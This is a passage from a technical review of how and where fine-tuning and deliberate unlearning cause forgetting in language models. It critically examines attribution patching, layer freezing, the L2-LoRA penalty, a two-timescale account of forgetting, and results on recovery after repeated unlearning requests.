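The researchers also applied the logit lens to every layer and scored the resulting predictions. Fine-tuning improved these scores mainly in the later layers, so they conclude that it leaves the model's core capabilities intact. The scores don't justify this conclusion, because they cover only the task the model was learning. The lens also depends on the output mapping, which fine-tuning had changed.

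The layers in roughly the last tenth of the network's depth changed most as measured by CKA, which does not use the output mapping. This was true of all four models on all six datasets.

### What attribution patching measures

To estimate importance, the researchers used edge attribution patching. This method treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the embeddings, attention heads, feed-forward networks and output scores. An edge carries the output of one node to the input of a later one. The method has four steps:

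1. Run the fine-tuned model on a normal input and record the signal on every edge.
2. Run it on a corrupted copy that lacks the crucial information, and record the signals again. For a review, the corrupted copy has a placeholder in place of words such as "tedious". For a question, the placeholder replaces the answer in the passage, and for a translation it replaces every English word.
3. On the normal input, calculate how sensitive the result is to each node's input. The result here is the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one.
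4. Multiply the change in each edge's signal by that sensitivity.

For an edge from node u to node v, this gives

S(u→v) = |average over inputs of g_v · Δa|

where Δa is the difference between the normal and corrupted signals and g_v is the gradient of the result with respect to v's input. If Δa is (0.5, −0.2) and g_v is (2, 1), the product is 0.8, so corrupting this edge should reduce the right answer's lead by about 0.8.

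This is only an estimate, because the gradient describes very small changes. The researchers therefore replaced the signals on the 400 highest-scoring edges with those from the corrupted run. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% when they replaced 400 random edges. The method finds edges that matter more than average, but the large losses from random edges suggest that the rest of the network matters too.

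### How far change and importance coincide

The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the highest importance scores. The researchers call the relation weak based on layer-by-layer plots, but they report no correlation coefficient.

They also measured how concentrated each quantity is, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ_ℓ p_ℓ log p_ℓ / log L

where p_ℓ is layer ℓ's share of the total and L is the number of layers. A value of 1 means an even spread, and 0 means that everything is in one layer. Importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, lower than attention change. In a 16-layer network, those values correspond to an even spread over about three to eight layers.

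Part of this contrast comes from the method. The importance figures include only the top 400 edges, which removes many small contributions, while the attention figures include every head. In GPT-2 Small, those 400 edges still involved between 80 and 109 of the model's 144 attention heads, depending on the dataset.

The results are still good evidence that a layer that changes a lot isn't necessarily very important. But they don't show which layers cause forgetting, because the scores measure importance for the newly trained task. A layer can be essential for that task without having changed, and a layer that matters little for it may have been essential for an ability the model has lost.

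### Freezing what two tasks share

The study tested models for forgetting on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on. Performance on the other task usually fell, and the researchers report that it fell further when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 edges. This would be expected if training had altered components needed for both tasks.

The paper's table doesn't support this for every model. Across its 24 pairs of tasks, the correlation is about 0.55 for Qwen2 and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.07 for GPT-2 Small, where the paper reports 0.5, and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, training on SQuAD reduced performance on Tatoeba translation by 88%, although the two tasks shared only 3.5% of their top edges. It reduced performance on Yelp by 2%, where the overlap was 47%.

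An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers froze the components that two tasks shared, trained the rest of the network on one task, and tested it on the other. In all nine cases, across two models, performance on the other task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning. The gains ranged from 2%, for Qwen2 trained on translation and tested on sentiment, to 84%, for Qwen2 trained on question answering and tested on translation.

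Some of the loss would therefore not have happened without changes to the shared components. It is unclear how much, because the gains are percentages of the score after forgetting. If training had cut a score from 50 to 5, an 84% gain would raise it only to 9.2. The results also omit how well the models learned the new task with those components frozen.

The comparison lacks a control that freezes an equal number of random components. This matters because freezing enough of a network will usually reduce forgetting, wherever the damage arises. In their Qwen runs with 1% old text, Han and colleagues froze 96.6% of the output embeddings. Freezing the embeddings of the tokens that were rarest in the new data removed 68% of the forgetting, while freezing a random selection removed 66%. The choice mattered mainly for learning, which fell by 0.2% with the rare tokens frozen and by 4.4% with the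 random ones.

### Deliberate unlearning and the final layers

Some of the earlier evidence for changes in the final layers comes from unlearning, where developers train a model to stop revealing chosen knowledge. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked whether this training removes the knowledge or only prevents the model from using it. They trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to unlearn ten familiar concepts each, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games.

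Their analysis treats a feed-forward network as a memory:

M = m W_V, with m = f(W_K x)

Each row of W_V is a value vector, which may hold a piece of knowledge. The coefficients in m set how much each value vector contributes for input x. Unlearning could change the value vectors, the coefficients or the information that attention supplies, so the researchers restored each of these from the original model, usually in five consecutive layers at a time.

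They measured how close the restored model's token scores came to those of the original:

recovery = 1 − (squared error after restoring) / (squared error before restoring)

The errors are averages over the next 30 tokens of answers to questions about the concept. A recovery of 1 means the original scores have fully returned.

| Restored from the original model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
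| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Above 0.3 or 0.4 |
| Feed-forward coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | Above 0.9 at best |

Restoring attention also changes the coefficients in later layers. To separate the effects, Hong and colleagues repeated the test while holding the other quantities at their values in the unlearned model. Restoring attention then recovered only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the coefficients in the last three layers still recovered 0.8 or more. Unlearning had evidently left most of the knowledge in place and changed how the last layers used it.

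This doesn't show that the harmful weight changes were in the last layers. The value vectors are parameters, but the coefficients are activations, which depend on all the earlier layers. If training had changed layer 5 in a way that disturbed the coefficients in layer 31, restoring those coefficients would repair the answer even though the harmful change was in layer 5. A direct test would restore the original W_K weights in the last layers and let the model compute its own coefficients.

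The experiment rules out the output mapping as the main cause of the forgetting. The researchers found that the output table and the normalisation parameters had hardly changed, with cosine similarities above 0.999, but conceded that even such small changes might matter. The recovery scores are better evidence, because the original token scores largely returned while the unlearned model's output table was still in place. That table therefore can't have caused most of the loss.

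Unlearning may also affect different layers from accidental forgetting because it has a different objective. In ordinary fine-tuning, a layer adds to the old loss only if its gradients for the old and new data point in opposing directions. The simplest form of unlearning instead raises the old loss directly, by moving the weights along its gradient, g(old). In a small step with learning rate η, layer ℓ then contributes

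η ‖g_ℓ(old)‖²

This is never negative and is largest where the gradient is largest, which is often near the output. Practical methods add further terms. For example, Gradient Difference, one of the methods Hong and colleagues used, also penalises changes in the model's predictions on other text. A small change in the last layers may be an easy way to meet both objectives, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and does not target old answers.

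But the two kinds of forgetting are partly linked. With each pass through the unlearning data, the models' answers to unrelated questions also moved further from their original answers. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* that unlearning methods tend either to leave the targeted knowledge recoverable or to damage general performance.

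### Tracing knowledge to the lower layers

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, presented at AAAI, place the knowledge that needs protection in the lower layers. They used causal tracing, which adds random noise to part of the input, making the right answer less probable, and then restores one clean hidden state at a single position and layer. The effect of that state is

IE = P(answer | noisy input, state restored) − P(answer | noisy input)

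If noise reduces the answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.10 and restoring the state raises it to 0.35, the effect is 0.25. The researchers added up these effects over the tokens of the correct output, averaged them over many examples, and calculated each layer's share.

In Llama-2-7B, restoring hidden states had the strongest effects in the lower layers for mathematics, code and everyday reasoning. In versions trained further on such material, including MetaMath-7B and CodeLlama-7B, the strongest effects were in higher layers. The researchers conclude that pretrained knowledge is mainly in the lower layers and task knowledge in the higher ones. But a hidden state contains the results of every layer below it, so restoring it shows where useful information is present, not which weights store it. The original and further-trained models also answered the same kinds of question, so the upward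 shift does not directly compare old knowledge with new.

The training experiments are more convincing. The researchers trained models on mathematics with only a few layers unfrozen, starting from either end of the network. They measured general knowledge with MMLU and the new skill with AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems.

| Layers trained | MMLU | AddSub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95% | 3.29% |
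| Lowest 2 | 40.37% | 3.29% |
| Lowest 4 | 41.45% | 4.05% |
| Lowest 6 | 41.71% | 11.14% |
| Highest 2 | 43.85% | 13.42% |
| Highest 4 | 43.68% | 14.68% |
| Highest 6 | 43.88% | 17.22% |

Changing only the two lowest layers lowered the MMLU score by 3.6 points and did not improve arithmetic. Changing the six highest layers had almost no effect on MMLU and improved arithmetic the most. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that changes to the last layers cause most of the forgetting.

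It still doesn't show how much the lower layers contribute when the whole network trains. MMLU scores fell less as more of the lower layers became trainable, perhaps because two layers alone had to change more disruptively. With ordinary LoRA, however, the lower layers changed considerably, and the size of the weight changes hardly matched the tracing results. The researchers measured only two kinds of attention matrix for this comparison.

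Their remedy, L2-LoRA, penalises weight changes more heavily in the lower layers. Training Llama-7B on everyday reasoning lowered its MMLU score from 29.8% to 23.1% with ordinary LoRA, but only to 28.3% with L2-LoRA. Guessing gives about 25% on this test, so the original model had little measurable knowledge to lose. The researchers also didn't try the same penalty on the upper layers, which would have shown whether the choice of layers matters.

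### Different tests or different data

Two of the studies Han and colleagues cite, by Gu and Feng and by Zheng and colleagues, tested causes by freezing parts of the network, and they still reached different conclusions about where forgetting occurs. Han and colleagues attribute such conflicts to measures that don't test causes, but that can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the disagreements come from the choice of test. In the Korean runs with 1% old text, freezing the output table helped and resetting output embeddings did not, but moving all parameters halfway back to their old values reversed most of the forgetting. Abro and Tahir's repair also changed matrices throughout the network. A later repair across the network can therefore succeed where resetting one component fails. Hong and colleagues' results may also be compatible with those of the L2-LoRA experiments, since changed weights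 in the lower layers could produce the wrong coefficients in the last layers.

Other disagreements come from the training data. In the clearest example, Han and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on either English or Korean instructions, using the same learning rate and the same test of forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward networks prevented more forgetting than freezing attention when the instructions were in English, but much less when they were in Korean.

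Zhao and colleagues found that tuning only the last fifth of a model raised perplexity more than tuning only the first fifth, whereas in the L2-LoRA experiments, training the lowest layers caused the forgetting. This conflict remains unexplained. Both tests trained only one part of the network, so the type of intervention can't account for the difference, but the models, training data and measures of forgetting all differed. Measuring both perplexity and MMLU after each of Zhao and colleagues' runs would show whether the measure alone is responsible.

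## Whether local damage spreads with longer training

Studies of forgetting also differ in how long they train their models. Zhang and colleagues could fully restore their Llama-2 models early in fine-tuning but not later, so studies that reach different conclusions may have looked at different stages of the same process. Early training might change only the output mapping or the last layers, and longer training might then damage the rest of the network.

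The idea that local damage spreads with longer training combines two claims. One is that damage deepens, meaning the model first stops using an ability and later loses the representations behind it. The other is that damage spreads from a few layers to many. Damage could deepen without spreading, for example if a middle layer first suppresses an ability and the representations in that layer later decay.

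### An artificial grammar with rules to delete

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked how damage deepened in small transformers that had learned an artificial grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sequence begins as one of 24 symbols. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, producing the 16 tokens the model reads. At each level, a symbol has six possible replacement pairs, which are synonyms because they all stand for that symbol. No pair stands for two different symbols, so there is only one way to trace a valid sequence back to its start.

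Level 1 rules produce the tokens, and level 4 rules replace the starting symbol. Generating a sequence takes 15 rule choices, which allows about 11 trillion valid sequences.

The main network had four layers and 12.6 million parameters, and was trained on 128 million sequences. The researchers then deleted half of the rules at every level, which left three synonyms for each symbol (m_keep = 3) and made all but one in 32,768 of the original sequences impossible. They continued training on sequences made with only the remaining rules, with no explicit penalty for using the deleted ones.

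Luo and colleagues measured three things during this training, including how often the model used deleted rules. At each checkpoint, they had the model write 8,192 sequences, traced them back through the original grammar, and calculated the share of choices that followed a deleted rule. This share was one half before fine-tuning.

To test the representations, they took a sequence made with the remaining rules and swapped one rule for a deleted synonym. Both versions call for the same next token, so a model that knows the synonym should represent them alike. The score is

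q = (1/d) × average of ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)

where x and x′ are the two versions and ĥ is the representation after the final normalisation, with each of its d = 512 numbers rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score near 1 means that the model treats the synonyms as equivalent. For comparison, the researchers also replaced a symbol with a different one, which changes what the sequence stands for.

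Finally, they measured the loss on the last token in three kinds of sequence: some used only remaining rules, some used only deleted rules, and some used remaining rules for the four choices that lead to the last token and deleted rules everywhere else. The third kind was the most informative, because a model can still read the deleted rules in the context and predict the last token if it has only stopped producing them, but not if it no longer understands them.

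### The fast stage

The share of deleted rules in the model's output fell from one half to nearly zero at every level, starting with level 1 and ending with level 4. The time this took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to

t_ℓ ∝ m_keep^(ℓ/2)

With three synonyms left, that is about 1.7 units of time at level 1, 3 at level 2, 5.2 at level 3 and 9 at level 4. The length of a unit depends on the training settings.

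The proposed explanation starts from how much the correct predictions change. At level 1, about six tokens can follow the first token of a pair before the deletion, each with a probability of 1/6. Afterwards, three can follow, each with a probability of 1/3, so all six probabilities have to move by 1/6. At higher levels, the next token depends on several rule choices in a row. Different combinations of choices can lead to the same token, which dilutes the effect of deleting rules. Luo and colleagues estimate the typical change in a token's probability as

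δ_ℓ ≈ √[(1/m_keep^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ) / v]

where m is the original number of synonyms and v is the number of symbols. If the time needed is inversely proportional to this change, and m_keep is much smaller than m, the time grows as m_keep^(ℓ/2).

However, three is not much smaller than six. The full formula predicts that suppression takes 3.8 times as long at level 4 as at level 1, while the simplified formula predicts 5.2 times. Rescaling time by the simplified formula makes the measured curves roughly coincide, but a difference of this size would be hard to see in runs that last up to ten million steps.

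Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about time is justified only at level 1. They checked it with a linearised copy of the network. The copy's outputs change in direct proportion to its weights, so its internal features cannot adapt. The copy began to drop the deleted rules as early as the real network did at level 1, but later than the real network at higher levels, so at those levels the real network must adapt its features even during the fast stage.

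A rule's level affected the time to learn it much more than the time to suppress it. In the original training, the time to learn level ℓ grew as m^(ℓ+1), so level 4 took about 36 times as long as level 2. Suppressing level 4 took only 3 times as long as suppressing level 2. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning is faster because it can reuse representations that the original training had to build.

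### Steady pushes and accumulated noise

The model could still process the deleted rules correctly long after it had stopped producing them. The similarity score stayed close to 1, and the loss remained near the best possible value when deleted rules appeared only in the context. Both measures got worse at about the same time, after orders of magnitude more training. The similarity scores for levels 1, 2 and 3 also began to fall at about the same time.

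A prompting test gave similar results. The researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence from the original grammar, in which about half of the choices followed deleted rules. For most of fine-tuning, the model usually identified which symbol this half stood for and completed the sequence with the remaining rules. Much later, it often produced a second half that didn't fit the first. The model hardly ever used deleted rules in its completions, even while it could still interpret the ones in the prompt. The representations behind an ability may therefore remain even when changing the prompt doesn't bring the ability back.

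Luo and colleagues attribute the fast stage to a steady push from the new data and the slow stage to noise. Each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient, and these random differences gradually move the weights. The two explanations predict different effects of the learning rate η. With Adam, each step is roughly η in size. If every step goes in the same direction, a weight has moved a distance of ηt after t steps. If each step is equally likely to go either way, the steps average out to zero, but their squares add up to tη², so the typical distance is √(tη²), or η√t. Solving for the number of steps needed to move a distance D gives

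steady push: t = D/η

noise: t = (D/η)²

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, updates in a consistent direction move a weight by 0.01 in 100 steps, while random updates take 10,000. Cutting the learning rate to a third raises these numbers to 300 and 90,000.

The experiments matched both predictions. At learning rates η of 3 × 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, the curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when plotted against ηt, and the similarity curves coincided when plotted against η²t. Later in training, the distance of all the weights from their old values also grew roughly as √t, as expected under noise.

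If this explanation is right, a lower learning rate over more steps can give the same suppression with less damage to representations. With a third of the learning rate and three times as many steps, a steady push moves the weights equally far, but noise moves them only 1/√3 (58%) as far.

In a further test, Luo and colleagues removed much of the steady pressure on tokens that were already suppressed. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token scoring more than 8 nats below the top-scoring token at that position, which makes it about 3,000 times less probable than the top token. The model's use of deleted rules then stopped falling at a small value, but the representations decayed exactly as before, so further pressure on suppressed tokens wasn't the cause.

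In the account by Han and colleagues, a constant push moves the output embeddings of tokens that are absent from the new data. Deleting rules from the grammar removes combinations of tokens, but nearly all the individual tokens still occur, so the grammar result does not count against their account.

### Holding the weights near their old values

If drift away from the old weights destroys representations, pulling the weights back should protect them. Luo and colleagues added such a pull after every step:

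θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

Here θ₀ is the old value of a weight θ, and λ sets the strength of the pull. A weak pull delayed the loss of representations, and a strong enough one prevented it for the whole run. The model still suppressed the deleted rules in both cases, because that needed only a small change in the weights. So a method that keeps weights close to their old values can preserve an ability internally even though the model stops using it.

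Ordinary weight decay instead pulls each weight toward zero. Acting alone, it multiplies a weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step, which leaves about 37% of the weight after 1/(ηλ) steps. For a learning rate η of 10⁻⁴ and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, this would take 100,000 steps. When this decay time was shorter than the slow stage, the representations decayed earlier.

For these tests, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to identify symbols in sequences made with the remaining rules, then tested it on sequences with a deleted rule. They reported the best result from any layer. If even the best probe fails, or the similarity score is low, the model now represents the synonyms differently from each other, but it may still hold some information about them in another form.

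Luo and colleagues also retrained the model on the original grammar, starting from different points in fine-tuning. When retraining started between the two stages, the model relearned the deleted rules at levels 2 to 4 faster than a network with random weights learned them. From the latest starting point, it was still faster only at level 4. Relearning had begun to slow while the probe was still nearly perfect, so slower relearning alone doesn't show that representations have decayed. The rules become less probable as fine-tuning continues, and reversing this takes more steps. The retraining results come from a single random seed.

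### Separation in time, not by layer

The results fit the idea that an ability first goes unused and then decays, since behaviour changes before the representation does. But the study did not freeze or restore individual layers, so it doesn't show whether the early change is in the output mapping or elsewhere in the network.

A similarity score near 1 doesn't mean the body of the network is unchanged either. The score compares two inputs in the same version of the model, not one input before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning rotated or shifted all representations together, the synonyms would still match and the score would be 1. The result from the linearised network suggests that some features do change early. The formula for the fast stage places the early change in the output layer only by assumption, because it comes from an idealised model with fixed features and a trainable output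 layer.

The network's input and output embeddings are also tied, so a change to the output table would change the input embeddings too. A better test of where the damage lies would be to restore the old output mapping just after suppression, without changing the input embeddings, and check whether the deleted rules return. Repeating this for each layer and at later checkpoints would show whether the damage spreads.

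### From two languages to one

The same order of events appeared in a small language model. Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then trained it further on English alone. French disappeared from the model's output well before 100 steps (about 3.3 million tokens).

To test the model's representations of French, the researchers compared ordinary French sentences with copies that had every word shuffled except the first and last. A model that understands French should represent the two differently. After about 100 steps of fine-tuning, the two sets of representations quickly became more alike. The model also got worse at predicting the start of an English sentence after a French context, and by the end of fine-tuning, a meaningful French context barely helped it predict French.

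Retraining on both languages supports this timing. A model retrained from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, but one retrained from step 1,000 or later needed almost as much training as a model that had only ever learned English. The results were similar when the researchers kept French and removed English, and when they used Turkish in place of French.

The gap between the stages was much shorter here than in the grammar. Han and colleagues used 40 million tokens of Korean, about twelve times as many as the bilingual model had seen when its French representations began to decay. If larger models followed the same timing, ordinary fine-tuning on a new language would often last well into the second stage. But the models and learning rates are too different to apply the figure directly.

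The second stage may also have a different cause in the bilingual model. In the grammar experiments, the model eventually had almost nothing left to learn, so its average gradient was close to zero and mostly noise remained. The bilingual model kept improving on English, so consistent gradients from the English text could have overwritten its French. Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate only in the grammar experiments, so they haven't tested the noise explanation on natural language.

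The evidence from larger models is weaker. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on Python code that used only one style of indentation or one way of formatting strings. They found a similar separation only in limited cases. All their experiments used supervised training, so reinforcement learning may behave differently. The main results also concern data that is narrower than the earlier training data but contains nothing new. When the researchers replaced the rules at one level of the grammar with new ones, the model first got worse and then had to relearn that level and those above it.

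### A hundred requests to unlearn

Research on deliberate unlearning has tested larger models for longer. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B to forget chosen texts in response to either one request or up to 100 in succession. They then briefly retrained the models to check whether the knowledge returned.

They call forgetting reversible if this retraining restores performance on the chosen texts, and catastrophic if the model also gets worse on texts it was meant to keep. They use "catastrophic" to describe what the model loses, regardless of where in the network the damage lies.

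Besides CKA, they used three kinds of measurement. They compared each layer's main direction of variation before and after unlearning. They also estimated Fisher information, the average squared gradient of each parameter, which indicates how sensitive the loss is to that parameter. Finally, they measured how far a layer's average activation had moved in the plane of the original model's two main directions. Averaging this movement over all L layers gives the mean PCA distance:

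D = (1/L) Σ_ℓ ‖p_ℓ(new) − p_ℓ(old)‖

where p_ℓ is the position of layer ℓ's average activation in that plane. Like the distance between averages that Zhao and colleagues used, it detects shared shifts but doesn't account for scale, so a few layers with large activations could dominate it.

After a single request, all of these measures stayed close to their original values. CKA was nearly 1 at every layer, and brief retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. The main directions changed slightly, in the early layers as well as the last ones.

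Repeated requests could do much more damage. The table shows results for Yi-6B with gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the chosen texts. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on those texts and 65.5% on the texts it was meant to keep.

| Learning rate | Requests | Chosen texts, after unlearning | Chosen texts, after retraining | Kept texts, after retraining | Mean PCA distance, before and after retraining |
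|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% | 9.6, 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 11.5, 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 58.7% | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 133.2, 104.6 |

Whether retraining could restore the model's accuracy depended on both the learning rate and the number of requests. After 100 requests at the two lower rates, the model had lost most of its accuracy but could regain all of it. At the highest rate, it mostly recovered after 6 requests but hardly at all after 100. This difference was hard to predict from test scores before retraining, since 9.1% and 0.0% both look like near-total loss. The PCA distance was more than ten times larger in the model that couldn't recover.

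If we use the number of requests as a rough substitute for training steps, recovery gets worse as η²t increases, as Luo and colleagues would predict for noise. Recovery doesn't follow the order of ηt, because the run with 6 requests would then have recovered best. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are four runs and the one with 6 requests also had much less text for retraining. Gradient ascent also pushes the weights steadily by design, so noise may not be the main cause of the damage.

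The models in this table were retrained on the same texts they had been made to forget, so the retraining could have taught them those texts again as well as restored what was left. Two of the models became more accurate on those texts than the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by retraining improves the representations, but extra training on the tested texts is a simpler explanation. Giving the original model the same extra training would show which explanation is right.

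The failure at the highest rate is better evidence of severe damage, since even training on the answers raised accuracy to only 2%. But that model had also lost the texts it was meant to keep, so it had broken down generally. A common privacy test, which measures how well a model's probabilities separate the chosen texts from others, did not detect this breakdown. After retraining, the broken model scored 74.5, higher than the original model's 70.8.

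The boundary between reversible and irreversible loss is imprecise, and Xu and colleagues concede that exact thresholds are hard to define. One of their tests used negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method that penalises agreement with the chosen texts. They describe the loss after six NPO requests at the highest learning rate as mild and easily recoverable, but in their figures accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.6% and was still 71.2% after retraining.

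### Whether reversible damage is local

Xu and colleagues argue that reversible forgetting comes from small or local changes and irreversible forgetting from large changes spread over many layers. They write the change in the network's output as

f_new(x) − f_old(x) ≈ Σ_i T_i + Σ_(i<j) T_ij + …

where T_i is the effect of the change in layer i alone, and T_ij is the additional effect of the changes in layers i and j together. When the changes are small, the single-layer terms dominate, and the model should be easy to restore. When they are large, the combined terms take over.

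Small changes can be reversible without being local, because the sum of single-layer terms includes every layer. Suppose each of 32 layers has an effect of size ε on its own and each pair has a combined effect of ε². If ε is 0.001, the single-layer effects add up to 0.032 and the 496 pairs to only 0.0005. If ε is 0.1, the totals are 3.2 and 5.0. The combined effects are now larger, but the same 32 layers changed in both cases, so damage can become irreversible without spreading to any new layer.

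The experiments varied the learning rate and the number of requests, which control how much the network changes but not where. A fair test would make equally large changes to a few layers of one model and many layers of another, then compare how well each recovers.

In one test, restricting unlearning to selected parameters did not make the loss easy to reverse. The test used WAGLE, a technique that updates only the parameters with the most influence on the chosen texts. After 50 unlearning requests, accuracy on those texts had fallen from 78.9% to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the kept texts raised it to only 46.9%. However, the selected parameters may lie at many depths in the network.

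*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* presents this as a case of seemingly irreversible loss without wider damage, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy on the kept texts fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. The retraining didn't include the forgotten texts, and in the main experiments retraining on even a tenth of them restored performance. The PCA distance was 11.8, nearly the same as the 11.5 of a model that recovered completely when retrained on the forgotten texts. The difference in recovery may therefore be due more to the retraining data than to the state of the network.

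Earlier results suggest different answers about how the location of damage changes during training. Han and colleagues found that restoring old output embeddings did more harm late in training than early, as it would if damage spread from the output into the body of the network. In the experiments with invented biographies, however, changes in the representations seemed to start in the lower layers and move upward. Neither study measured how much each layer contributes to forgetting at different points in training, which would require freezing the same groups of parameters in runs of different lengths.
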